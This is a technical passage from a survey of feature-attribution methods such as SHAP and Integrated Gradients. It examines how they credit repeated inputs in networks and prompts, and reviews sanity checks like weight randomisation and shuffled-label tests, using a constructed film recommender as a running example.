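A version that needs less computation uses the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features in S are fixed and the others vary. Létoffé and colleagues implemented it by giving the SHAP software a new model that returns 1 if the prediction is unchanged and 0 if it is not. They tested it on six small decision trees, with 112 possible inputs in total. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the inputs, and the modified version did so for none. However, earlier work had selected these trees to display the problem. The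 modified version also offers no guarantee, because if a classifier already answers only yes or no, the new model is identical to the original or its reverse, and any problem with the ranking remains.

The stricter payoff doesn't by itself solve the problem of repeated context. In the constructed recommender, the prediction is that the first film has the higher logit, and a tie counts as a different prediction. If all four positions can vary separately, the only minimal sufficient set is c1, o1 and o2. With c1 and o1 fixed at 1 and o2 at 0, the margin is 10 − 9c2, which is positive for either value of c2. If c1 can also vary, the margin can fall to −8. So c1, o1 and o2 score 1/3 each, and the context gets a third of the credit for a choice that it does not affect.

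If the check considers only inputs whose copies agree, the constructed margin is o1 − o2. Fixing o1 and o2 is then enough to determine the margin. Each scores 1/2, and the context scores zero. Guarantees, like SHAP values, therefore depend on which inputs we allow.

The choice also arises in nuSHAP, the software that Létoffé and colleagues describe in their overview. For complex models, nuSHAP checks a guarantee only against a sample of inputs, which can be the training data or artificial inputs. The copies of a feature always match in the training data but often differ in the artificial inputs that SHAP generates.

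Létoffé and colleagues used SHAP's own samples to compare the two programs on 11 datasets. They scored how well the top five features matched from 0 to 1, giving the highest ranks the most weight. When they ranked features by the size of their SHAP scores, the average agreement was 0.84 on an iris dataset, 0.42 on a spam dataset and 0.00 on MNIST's handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which fits the MNIST result better than the iris result.

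Low agreement also does not prove that nuSHAP is right about the network. An image has hundreds of pixels, and fixing a modest number of them may leave no other matching image in the sample. Those pixels then count as a sufficient set, whatever the network would do with images outside the sample. Testing nuSHAP against known sufficient sets would be more informative than comparing it with SHAP.

### What Apollo Research asks of Integrated Gradients

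The case for IG is stronger when the question is about the total change from baseline to input. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a method that uses IG to find the parts of a network that work together. IG measures how much each feature in one layer influences each feature in the next, and researchers then look for groups of features that interact strongly.

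For this purpose, Apollo needs a measure of how strong a connection is, which covers more than how the output would respond to a small change. A saturated connection still counts as strong if it raised the next feature's activation along the path from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also applies to IG between layers, but Apollo's use does not depend on the conclusions it rules out.

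Apollo chose IG for five properties: completeness, linearity, sensitivity, implementation invariance and consistency under changes of coordinates. If the input and baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, sensitivity requires that feature to have a nonzero attribution. Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to have the same attributions, which Deep SHAP violates.

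Consistency under changes of coordinates matters more inside a network than at its input. Input features such as age and income have separate meanings, but a hidden layer's activations form a vector that we can describe along any set of axes. Suppose that a constructed layer has activations z1 = 3 and z2 = 4, with a baseline of zeros, and that the next feature is

f = z1 + z2 + 0.01(4z1 − 3z2)² × z1

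The last term and its partial derivatives are zero along the straight line from the baseline to (3, 4), so IG gives z1 a score of 3 and z2 a score of 4. Baseline Shapley also evaluates the function at (3, 0) and (0, 4), and gives z1 5.16 and z2 1.84. If we rotate the axes so that one points along the activation vector, the activations become 5 and 0, and Baseline Shapley no longer evaluates the function at those two points. What Baseline Shapley measures about the constructed function therefore depends on the choice of axes, while IG follows the same line under either choice.

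This is a good reason to prefer a straight path, but the claim that only IG has the five properties needs care. Apollo's argument uses a result from cost-sharing theory to narrow the choice to path methods, which add up slopes along a route from baseline to input. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found a gap in several arguments that borrow from that theory. The theory deals with costs that rise with demand and charges that are never negative, but a network's output can fall and attributions can have either sign.

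They close the gap with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may receive a negative attribution if the output never falls along any path that moves each feature steadily from baseline to input. IG satisfies this axiom, so the gap weakens the original proofs more than the case for IG. Sarpong and Commey add that the uniqueness proofs still assume a particular class of methods and a particular path. The proofs therefore support IG for people who accept those restrictions, but do not show that every sensible attribution must agree with it.

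The axioms also don't specify a baseline, so the baselines used for adjacent layers can be inconsistent. Suppose an activation z is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, and the next layer computes ReLU(z − 3). The next layer's average activation is 0.5, but its activation at the average z of 2 is 0. If every layer uses its average activation as the baseline, the attributions to z add up to the next layer's change from 0, but that layer's own baseline is 0.5.

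To score a connection over many inputs, Apollo's researchers square the attributions, average them and take the square root. *The Local Interaction Basis* avoids a plain sum because positive and negative attributions from different inputs could cancel. This average still treats copies as separate features. If half the users of the constructed recommender have a free evening, the two copies' attributions for the margin are +9 and −9 for those users and 0 for the rest, so each copy scores 6.4. Those scores correctly show that both positions feed strongly into the margin. Scoring the context as a whole requires adding the copies' signed attributions within each input before squaring, which gives zero in this example.

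## Repeated passages in language-model prompts

Whole sentences and passages can repeat in a language model's prompt. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each number is a feature, but people usually want a score for a word or passage.

### From embeddings to passages

IG needs a reference embedding at every position. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses the embedding of the padding token, a filler that programs add to make texts equally long. IG moves every embedding in a straight line from the filler to the real token and scores each coordinate's contribution to the output. A token's score is the sum of its coordinates' scores, and a passage's score is the sum of its tokens'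 scores.

By completeness, the scores of all the tokens add up to the change in output from a filler prompt to the real one. Measures based on the size of the slopes lack this property. For example, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) compares its method with one that adds up the absolute slopes in a passage. Opposite effects cannot cancel in that sum, and longer passages tend to score higher.

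SHAP can treat each whole passage as a feature, instead of working with embeddings. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) does this for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and puts the results in the prompt. It calculates a Shapley value for each document's contribution to each token of the answer. With six documents, the exact calculation needs 64 prompts.

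### How prompts repeat themselves

Prompt templates often restate instructions, and searches often return overlapping passages. Multiple-choice questions repeat even more text if a program scores each answer separately by placing it after the same long prompt and calculating the answer's log-probability.

The constructed film recommender can take this form, with the description of the evening repeated in each film's prompt. Suppose the description fills 300 tokens, and each token adds 0.03 to the score of the film that follows. The description then adds 9 points to both films' scores, as the context did before, and IG again gives it 9 of the first film's 10 points. For the margin between the films, each description token gets +0.03 from one run and −0.03 from the other. These values cancel only if the analyst keeps their signs when adding them.

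The description occupies the same positions in both runs, so its tokens are exact copies. But two copies of a sentence within one prompt are different inputs, because the model also uses each token's position. A model that processes text from left to right can also use the first copy when it processes the second, but can't use the second when it processes the first. The symmetry axiom therefore doesn't guarantee the two copies equal credit.

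If both copies start from the same reference embeddings, IG's total for them equals the score of a single merged sentence, even if the network treats the copies differently.

Text also avoids one difficulty of the constructed recommender, where no user could produce c1 = 1 and c2 = 0. A prompt that contains an instruction once instead of twice is ordinary. Deleting other text can still change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about John, then one about Charlie, then one that begins with "He". Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John. Deletion also shifts the position of all later text, while replacing a passage with filler of the same length does not.

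### When either copy is enough

If two passages state the same fact, deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged. In that case, leave-one-out attribution, which deletes one passage at a time, gives both passages a score of zero.

ContextCite creates shortened prompts by dropping each sentence with probability 1/2. For each prompt, it measures the probability of the original answer and converts it to log-odds. It then fits a linear model to the log-odds, with one weight per sentence and a penalty (LASSO) that sets many weights to zero. In an example with 98 sentences, 32 shortened prompts were enough for a good fit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the linear model may fail when many sentences contain the same information, because the answer changes only when all of them are missing.

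A small calculation supports this. Suppose an output is 1 if at least one of k copies is in the prompt and 0 otherwise. Removing a particular copy changes the output from 1 to 0 only when the other k − 1 copies are absent too, which has probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. Without the penalty, the linear fit gives each copy a weight equal to this probability. The weights add up to 1 for two copies, 0.75 for three and about 0.04 for nine, whereas the copies' Shapley values always add up to 1.

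*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested ContextCite on long documents that state a fact more than once. Together, the copies received about as much credit as a fact stated once in a control document, which matches the calculation for two copies. The paper also examined a procedure for building attribution benchmarks that masks parts of a page, finds the part whose removal hurts the answer most, and discards ambiguous cases. The procedure kept 68 per cent of questions whose answer appeared once on the page, but 37 per cent of those whose answer appeared more than once. Benchmarks built this way will therefore contain few of the cases in which copies cause trouble.

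Equal credit for copies is sometimes what people want. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide revenue among the documents behind a summary, so two publishers that supply interchangeable documents get equal shares.

### RISE and information that appears only once

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score that repetition should not inflate. They call it RISE, for Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation. It divides the prompt into units C1 to Cₘ, such as instructions, retrieved passages and the question, and calculates

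Δᵢ = I(Cᵢ; T | all other units)

RISEᵢ = Δᵢ / (Δ1 + … + Δₘ + ε)

where T is the model's output and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The quantity I is conditional mutual information. It measures how much learning Cᵢ reduces uncertainty about T, on average, for someone who already knows the other units. The average runs over a distribution of prompts, since nothing in one fixed prompt is uncertain.

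Sengupta and colleagues prove that two exact duplicates of a passage both score zero. This holds even when the passage decides the answer, though they regard the zero scores as correctly ignoring repeated text. Suppose a passage is "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the model outputs whichever it reads. A single copy carries 1 bit of information about the output. With two copies, neither adds information once the other is known, so both have a Δ of 0.

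Dividing by the total makes this worse. If an unrelated unit carries 0.01 bits about the constructed output, its RISE score is about 0.01 when the decisive passage appears once and 1 when the passage appears twice, so repetition gives all the credit to a unit that hardly matters.

This result contradicts another proposition in the paper, that adding a redundant unit leaves the original units' scores unchanged. A second copy is redundant, yet it lowers the first copy's score from 0.99 to 0. The same flaw affects the paper's opening example, in which two people give the same directions to a café. The first is supposed to get the credit and the second almost none, but the formula gives them equal scores. Scoring the copies as a group, which the appendix allows, restores the missing bit.

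The experiments used GPT-2 and questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. Sengupta and colleagues duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of each prompt and kept only changes that left the output the same. They then measured how similar the rankings of the units stayed and how much the credit split among duplicates:

| Method | Rank correlation (higher is more stable) | Overlap of top five units | Splitting among duplicates (lower is better) |
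|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Removing units | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Attention here means the weights the model uses to combine information from different tokens. Attention did better than RISE on all three measures, including the one RISE was designed for. Sengupta and colleagues argue that attention looks stable because it spreads importance over repeated units, but the splitting score should have penalised that. Another table in the paper lists splitting scores of 0.06 to 0.10 and rank correlations of about 0.7 for RISE, which are hard to reconcile with these results.

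A second test, on 30 prompts with overlapping passages, compared the effect of removing the two highest-ranked units with the effect of removing the two lowest. The difference in log-probability averaged 3.79 for both RISE and leave-one-out, and −3.15 for attention. RISE and leave-one-out also had the same splitting score, 0.0139, and identical standard deviations, so the test provides no evidence that RISE improves on deleting one unit at a time.

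In a sample prompt, a faster version called RISE-Lite gave the question a score of about 0, while the method of removing units gave it 0.92. Sengupta and colleagues consider the 0.92 an error because removing a question disrupts any answer. But an answer does depend on its question, so a score near 0 poorly describes what the output depends on.

### What MinShap and Greedy PIG measure

*MinShap* also discounts redundant features. It keeps the marginal contributions of the Shapley formula but takes the smallest instead of the average:

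MinShapᵢ = minimum over S of ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

A positive MinShap score means the feature adds information no matter which other features are known, so exact copies both get zero, as under RISE. MinShap is meant to select the smallest set of features that predicts as well as all of them, and it assumes that only one such set exists. With copies there are at least two, each containing a different copy, and MinShap can discard both copies.

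The MinShap experiments used tabular data and trained a new predictor for each set of features, so they show which features are useful for prediction, which can differ from the features an existing network uses. In one simulation, two pairs of features each had a correlation of 0.9. The sets that MinShap selected in different runs had an average overlap of 0.91, compared with 0.71 for a method that leaves out one feature at a time. None of the simulations included exact copies of features.

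*Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different problem, finding a few features that are enough to reproduce the output. It starts from the case in which a network uses only the maximum of several redundant features. IG then gives them equal scores, so copies of one important feature can fill all the top ranks. This happens only while there are few copies, because IG's total for them stays fixed. If the total is 0.6 and the next feature has 0.1, five copies get 0.12 each and take the top five places, but seven copies get less than 0.09 each and rank below it.

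Greedy PIG addresses this by running IG in rounds. After each round, it selects the highest-scoring features, sets them to their real values in the baseline, and runs IG again on the rest. Once it has selected one copy, the other copies no longer affect the maximum, so they score zero.

How selecting one copy affects the other's score depends on how the network combines them. In the constructed mean with two copies, ((c1 + c2)/2) × o, selecting c1 leaves c2's score at 1/4. In the constructed product, c1 × c2 × o, selecting c1 raises c2's score from 1/3 to 1/2, because the output still requires both copies.

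Axiotis and colleagues tested Greedy PIG on 1,466 photographs by keeping only the top-ranked features and tracking the probability of the predicted class. The area under the curve was 0.85 for Greedy PIG and 0.26 for IG. Greedy PIG chooses features to raise this probability, so it should do well on this test. They also tested it on graphs and tabular data, but not on text.

For a constructed output that is 1 if either of two copies is present and 0 otherwise, the methods give:

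| Method | Scores of the two copies | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | How much does this copy add on average? |
| Greedy PIG | 1/2 and 0 | Which few inputs are enough? |
| MinShap | 0 and 0 | Does this copy add something whatever else is present? |
| RISE | 0 and 0 | What information does this copy alone carry? |
| Removing both copies | 1 for the pair | Does the output depend on the passage? |

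The Greedy PIG row assumes that the software divides the slope equally between tied copies. Someone who sees only the zeros from MinShap or RISE could conclude that the passage doesn't matter, even though deleting both copies would change the output completely.

### Preferences for certain words and positions

Attribution methods can also favour some words or positions over others. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two text classifiers, BERT and ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so no token or position carried information about the label. They trained ten versions of each classifier on each dataset, explained them with six methods, and recorded which token got the highest score in each sequence.

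Bias was measured as the distance between the distribution of the top tokens and an even spread, from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the maximum). For sequences of full stops and commas, the position bias of plain gradients was 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for IG and 0.26 on both models for Partition SHAP. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons, but BERT had less bias towards particular tokens in 15 of 18.

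The correct attributions may be uneven. A classifier trained on noise still computes some function of its input, and that function may depend more on the first token than on the tenth. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their measure combines bias in the network with bias in the method. The methods disagreed about the same networks, so the networks can't be the only source of the measured bias, although some disagreement is natural because some methods measure a local slope and others a change from a baseline.

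Their second experiment is closer to a prompt with repeated evidence. Each text had three sentences, and either all three described a cause and its effect or none did. The classifiers distinguished the two kinds of text with F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, above 0.98. Every set of three sentences appeared in all six orders, so a method that picked the same strong sentence in every order would pick each position a third of the time.

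With BERT, the methods slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. ModernBERT generally showed less bias, but for texts with causal statements its score was 0.11 under Partition SHAP and 0.01 under LIME. Here too, part of the preference may come from the network itself, because when three sentences support the same label, the data don't determine which one it should rely on.

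### Finding the passage that supplied an answer

Sun and colleagues removed this ambiguity by making each source give a different answer. For example, a language model may have learned that the football club Newport County is based in Newport, while a passage in the prompt places it in Ankara. The model's answer then shows whether the model relied on memory or the passage. Other prompts had two passages with different false answers, or one relevant and one irrelevant passage. The tests covered four datasets and five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

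They compared four methods: IG, replacement of one token at a time with filler, attention in the last layer, and a new method called MechLight. Attention heads move information between tokens. MechLight finds the head that most favours the model's answer over the alternative and uses that head's attention weights as scores.

One measure was how much the five highest scores reduced uncertainty about the source of the answer. With one conflicting passage, the reduction was about 20 per cent for replacing tokens, 17 per cent for MechLight and 9 per cent for IG and attention. With two, it was 25 per cent for MechLight and 18 per cent for replacing tokens, and IG and attention again did worse.

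IG was much better at finding the answer word itself. With one conflicting passage, the median reciprocal rank of that word (1 is perfect) was 0.31 for IG, 0.35 for MechLight and 0.18 for replacing tokens. With two passages, the averages were 0.44 for IG and 0.53 for MechLight.

All the methods had position biases when the passages were long. IG and token replacement favoured the later passage, near the question, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. Swapping the passages did not remove the pattern. Since the source was clear from the answer in each case, these biases are stronger evidence of error than a preference among three equally informative sentences.

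Sun and colleagues conclude that IG is of no value for showing how a model uses its context, but their results support that conclusion only for the version they tested. That version explained the logit of the given answer without comparing it with the alternative, as MechLight did, and that comparison is needed to answer the question. It also used only 10 steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed. IG might do better with more steps and the margin between the two answers as its target.

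The design also leaves out repetition. Its two passages always give different answers, because if they gave the same answer, an experimenter couldn't identify which one the model's answer came from. To test passages that give the same answer, an experimenter can delete each one separately, then both together, and compare the model's answers.

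## Tests that randomise the network or the labels

Tests with a known answer take work to set up because someone has to design the data, the network or the input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that don't need one. Both assume that an attribution should change when the network has learned something different. A heatmap that looks the same for a trained network and a random one can't help anyone find faults in the trained one.

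### Replacing trained weights with random ones

In the first test, the experimenter computes attributions for an image using the trained network, then replaces the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers and computes the attributions again. The experimenter repeats this with the next layer down, and so on until no trained weights are left. At each step, the experimenter measures how similar the new attributions are to the original ones. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained.

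Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 blocks, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared heatmaps by how they ranked the pixels' attributions, once with signs and once by absolute value, and by SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures patch by patch. A heatmap compared with random noise scored within 0.005 of zero on all these measures.

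Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it passes them back through each ReLU, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed, however many layers were randomised. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation heatmaps before and after complete randomisation were almost indistinguishable.

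IG passed only when the comparison kept the signs of its attributions. The rank correlation with signs fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. But the similarity of the absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible in IG's heatmap after several blocks had become random. Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP.

### Why multiplying by the input preserves the picture

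IG multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's distance from its baseline value, and randomising the network's weights changes only the gradient. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore get zero attribution whether or not the network is trained.

A simple case shows how much similarity this can produce. Suppose that a fraction q of a large picture's pixels are white, with value 1, and the rest are black, with value 0. Two linear networks have independent weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. With signs, the correlation between their IG attributions is zero on average. Between the absolute values, it is about

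(2/π)(1 − q) / (1 − 2q/π)

which is 0.58 if a fifth of the pixels are white. The two networks have nothing in common, so the similarity comes entirely from the black pixels that both must score as zero. If every pixel were white, the correlation would be zero.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports the same effect in real photographs. Multiplying a photograph separately by two unrelated sets of random numbers gave two pictures that still resembled each other.

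In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the multiplier by leaving it out. On an Inception network, this nearly halved the SSIM between heatmaps before and after randomisation. The main comparison used a single image, though the average over ten images was similar. GradientSHAP normally includes the same multiplier, and without it GradientSHAP and Deep SHAP also responded to randomisation.

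Without the multiplier, the average slopes no longer satisfy completeness. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the results with and without the multiplier to see how much of a heatmap comes from the input alone.

They found no such problem with text. In a BERT network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, randomisation completely changed IG's token scores, with or without the multiplier. The median cosine similarity between the scores before and after was close to zero, on a scale where 1 means the two lists are proportional and 0 means they are unrelated. They suggest this is because a token's score is a sum over the coordinates of its embedding, in which positive and negative values cancel. Embeddings also lack the visible outlines of a photograph.

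### Retraining on shuffled labels

In the second test, the experimenter shuffles the training labels so that they have no relation to the images, then trains a new network until it has memorised them. Adebayo and colleagues required training accuracy above 95 per cent. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. The experimenter then compares its attributions with those of a network trained on the true labels.

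Plain slopes and Grad-CAM again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive credit to most of a digit. The signs of IG's scores changed, but the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the heatmap for a legitimate explanation.

However, an attribution map that shows the digit may be correct. A network that has memorised random labels must still tell the images apart, and in pictures of white digits on black, only the strokes differ, so its output may depend on them.

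### How the choice of task affects the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, make a related objection to the weight test. Images in ordinary collections usually show one object in the middle. A random network may respond to that object simply because nothing else is there. A trained network should respond to it too, so similar heatmaps from the two networks may both be correct.

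They therefore designed tasks in which the heatmap for a trained network should highlight different parts of the input than the heatmap for a random one. In one task, half the digits were missing their lower half, and the network had to detect which. In another, each input combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed. Its heatmaps highlighted the espresso for the network trained on this task, but both photographs for a random network and for a pretrained one not trained on the task. Plain slopes gave the same result.

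These results rest on example heatmaps, and guided backpropagation could still be insensitive to the upper layers, because Yona and Greenfeld compared networks whose lower layers also differed. But the results do show that failing on one task does not prove that a method ignores the weights in general, a point that *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) repeats. Yona and Greenfeld also worry that nearly every method will pass once the tasks are chosen carefully, which would make the test too weak to distinguish between methods.

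### Noise and the order of randomisation

A test that rewards change also rewards noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove this for SSIM, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the heatmaps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Slopes in ReLU networks look much like noise, which may explain some of their success.

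Their second criticism is that when the top layers are randomised first, the lower ones still work as trained. If the output of those lower layers doesn't depend on a pixel, neither does the output of the whole network, so a faithful attribution must give that pixel zero both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the trained layers of an image classifier up to the twelfth and randomised the rest. In the LRP heatmaps, a lake's surface and the grass stayed unimportant, while faces and the outline of a fish stayed important.

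Some networks also have connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, which has such connections, the 1,000 logits still correlated with their original values after a single layer was randomised. If the output has not changed much, the heatmap should not change much either.

Binder and colleagues also found that the weight test conflicts with a test that covers parts of the image with blurred patches and tracks the network's output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than plain slopes and IG on the blurring test, but guided backpropagation did much worse on the weight test. We can't tell from this conflict which test is wrong. Images with blurred patches can be unlike those the network was trained on, and in AttributionLab's experiments with hand-set weights, tests that altered the image agreed only loosely with the known answer.

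### Revised versions of the weight test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair both faults. Their "smooth" version of the test randomises the network from the bottom layer upwards, so that no trained layers feed the random ones. It also averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing heatmaps.

Averaging made slope-based methods look worse, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise that averaging can remove therefore explains only a small part of the differences between methods.

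The "efficient" version doesn't compare heatmaps pixel by pixel. It sorts a heatmap's values into bins and computes their entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. Entropy is higher when the values are spread more evenly over the bins. The score is the relative rise after all the weights become random:

(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

Hedström and colleagues expect a heatmap's entropy to rise because a random network's output is less certain. They compared ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was best on all four, and none reached the entropy of a random heatmap.

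The efficient version has its own weakness, because a histogram does not record where the values are. If randomising the weights moved all the credit to different pixels but kept the same set of values, the score would be zero even though the attributions had changed completely.

Researchers still use these tests. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists weight randomisation as a measure of fidelity to the network. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies the efficient version to classifiers of remote-sensing images. It also uses a "random logit" test, which compares the heatmaps for two different classes and treats low similarity as good.

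### Can attributions expose a faulty network?

A method that responds to the weights may still not help anyone find a fault. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested this with four kinds of fault and 15 attribution methods, including IG and Kernel SHAP.

For the first fault, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network could classify the backgrounds alone with 97 per cent accuracy. They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that gave all the credit to the background. The SSIM was 0.70 for IG and 0.58 for Kernel SHAP, compared with almost zero for random heatmaps. Both methods therefore detected the background, though neither matched the ideal closely.

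The second fault was mislabelled training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared two heatmaps of the same picture, one from a network trained with the picture's correct label and one from a network trained with the wrong label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. One wrong label may change a network only slightly, so these heatmaps could be accurate, but they would not help anyone find the wrong label.

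The third fault, accidentally reset weights, repeated the 2018 test. Guided backpropagation and several related methods again failed to respond to the upper layers.

The last fault tested was giving a network the wrong kind of input. The test compared IG's heatmaps for pictures of clothing from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on digits. The heatmaps looked alike, with an SSIM of 0.69, but their pixel rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.003. We would expect this because IG multiplies the gradients from both networks by the same difference between input and baseline.

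Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the network's predictions and heatmaps. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings for three of the networks were:

| Network | Plain slopes | SmoothGrad | IG |
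|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

SmoothGrad averages the slopes over noisy copies of the image. With IG, participants gave the same median rating to the sound network and the one that relied on the background. Most noticed that the second network's heatmaps highlighted unexpected parts of the image, but many did not treat this as a reason to reject the network.

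The participants firmly rejected the networks with the other faults, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this reliance on the predictions may be specific to dogs. People who can't judge the predictions, as in an unfamiliar medical task, might rely more on the heatmaps, but the study does not show whether they would use the heatmaps well.

### The dead salmon and the random network

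In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of its brain appeared to respond, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem when a method finds a convincing explanation in a network that has learned nothing.

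Its remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. The alternative can be a network with random weights, but also one with a single random block, one trained on shuffled labels, or one from partway through training. The researcher scores how well the explanation fits the trained network, repeats the whole analysis on B alternative networks, and computes

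p = (1 + number of alternatives that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A small p means that the alternatives rarely do as well. With 20 alternatives, p can be as low as 0.048.

The paper's experiments use probes trained to read a fact from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers.

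The trained network can also do better than the random one. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings already explained about 45 per cent of the variance. This fell to about 38 per cent with random layers but rose slightly above the embeddings' level with trained layers, and the last trained layers did clearly better than the corresponding random ones.

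None of these experiments tested SHAP or IG. For attributions, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests scoring the fit by the correlation between attributions and the measured effects of interventions. In the constructed recommender, resetting any single position to zero lowers the margin by exactly that position's attribution, so the correlation is 1. It is also 1 for any random weights, because IG and Baseline Shapley are exact for every linear function. Every random alternative therefore scores as well as the trained network, and p is 1. This kind of test shows whether an explanation fits the trained network better than it would fit a random one, so a perfectly accurate explanation can fail it.

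According to the paper, random networks are the easier part of the problem, and the harder part is that several explanations can fit the same network equally well. Its example has two internal nodes that both copy the input, and an output of 1 if either node is 1. Keeping the first node and switching off the second reproduces every output, and so does the reverse. Setting one node to 1 while the input is 0 shows that both belong in the explanation, because the output becomes 1 whichever node we choose. Likewise, we can separate the copies in the constructed maximum only by giving them different values.

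### The constructed recommender under these tests

The constructed recommender passes the weight test because its attributions depend on its weights. Suppose we replace its weights of 9 for the context and 1 for the option feature with random weights of −2 and 3. For the usual user and films, the attributions of the constructed margin to c1, c2, o1 and o2 change from +9, −9, +1 and 0 to −2, +2, +3 and 0. But in the trained network, the context still accounts for 95 per cent of the total absolute attribution, even though it does not affect the choice.

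With shuffled labels, the result depends on the starting weights. In the constructed recommender, training never changes the context's weight, whatever the labels are. If both networks start with a context weight of 9, they keep it, and only the option feature's weight changes, from 1 to about 0. Their attributions are then almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. This similarity would be a useful warning that most of the absolute credit does not depend on the labels, but it could be mistaken for a fault in IG. If the second network starts from different random weights, the context's attributions change and the warning is lost.

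Repetition can also prevent the random-logit test from detecting the problem. If the context enters the constructed recommender at one position, the attributions to c, o1 and o2 are 9, 1 and 0 for the first film's logit and 9, 0 and 0 for the second's. Their cosine similarity is 0.99, so the test would flag the two explanations as nearly the same. With separate copies, the first film's attribution goes to c1 and o1, and the second's goes to c2. The similarity is then zero, the best possible result, although most of the value of both logits still comes from the same free evening.

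## A sequence of checks for networks with repeated inputs

The most direct way to test an attribution is to change the input and run the network again. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends this for finding out how a network would respond to a change. It cites researchers who studied clinical trials and concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain entry requirements had no effect on the survival result. They could have tested this conclusion directly by recalculating the result without those requirements.

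When inputs repeat, we also have to decide which positions should change together. We would start with checks that take only a few runs of the network and leave retraining until last.

A check that finds the context unimportant in the constructed recommender is worth little unless it can also find a context that matters. We therefore need a control. Its constructed margin is

c1 × o1 − c2 × o2

which equals c(o1 − o2) whenever the copies agree. Here c is 1 for a user who wants to see a favourite actor tonight and −1 for a user who would rather avoid one. For the usual films (o1 = 1, o2 = 0), changing c from 1 to −1 changes the constructed margin from 1 to −1 and flips the choice.

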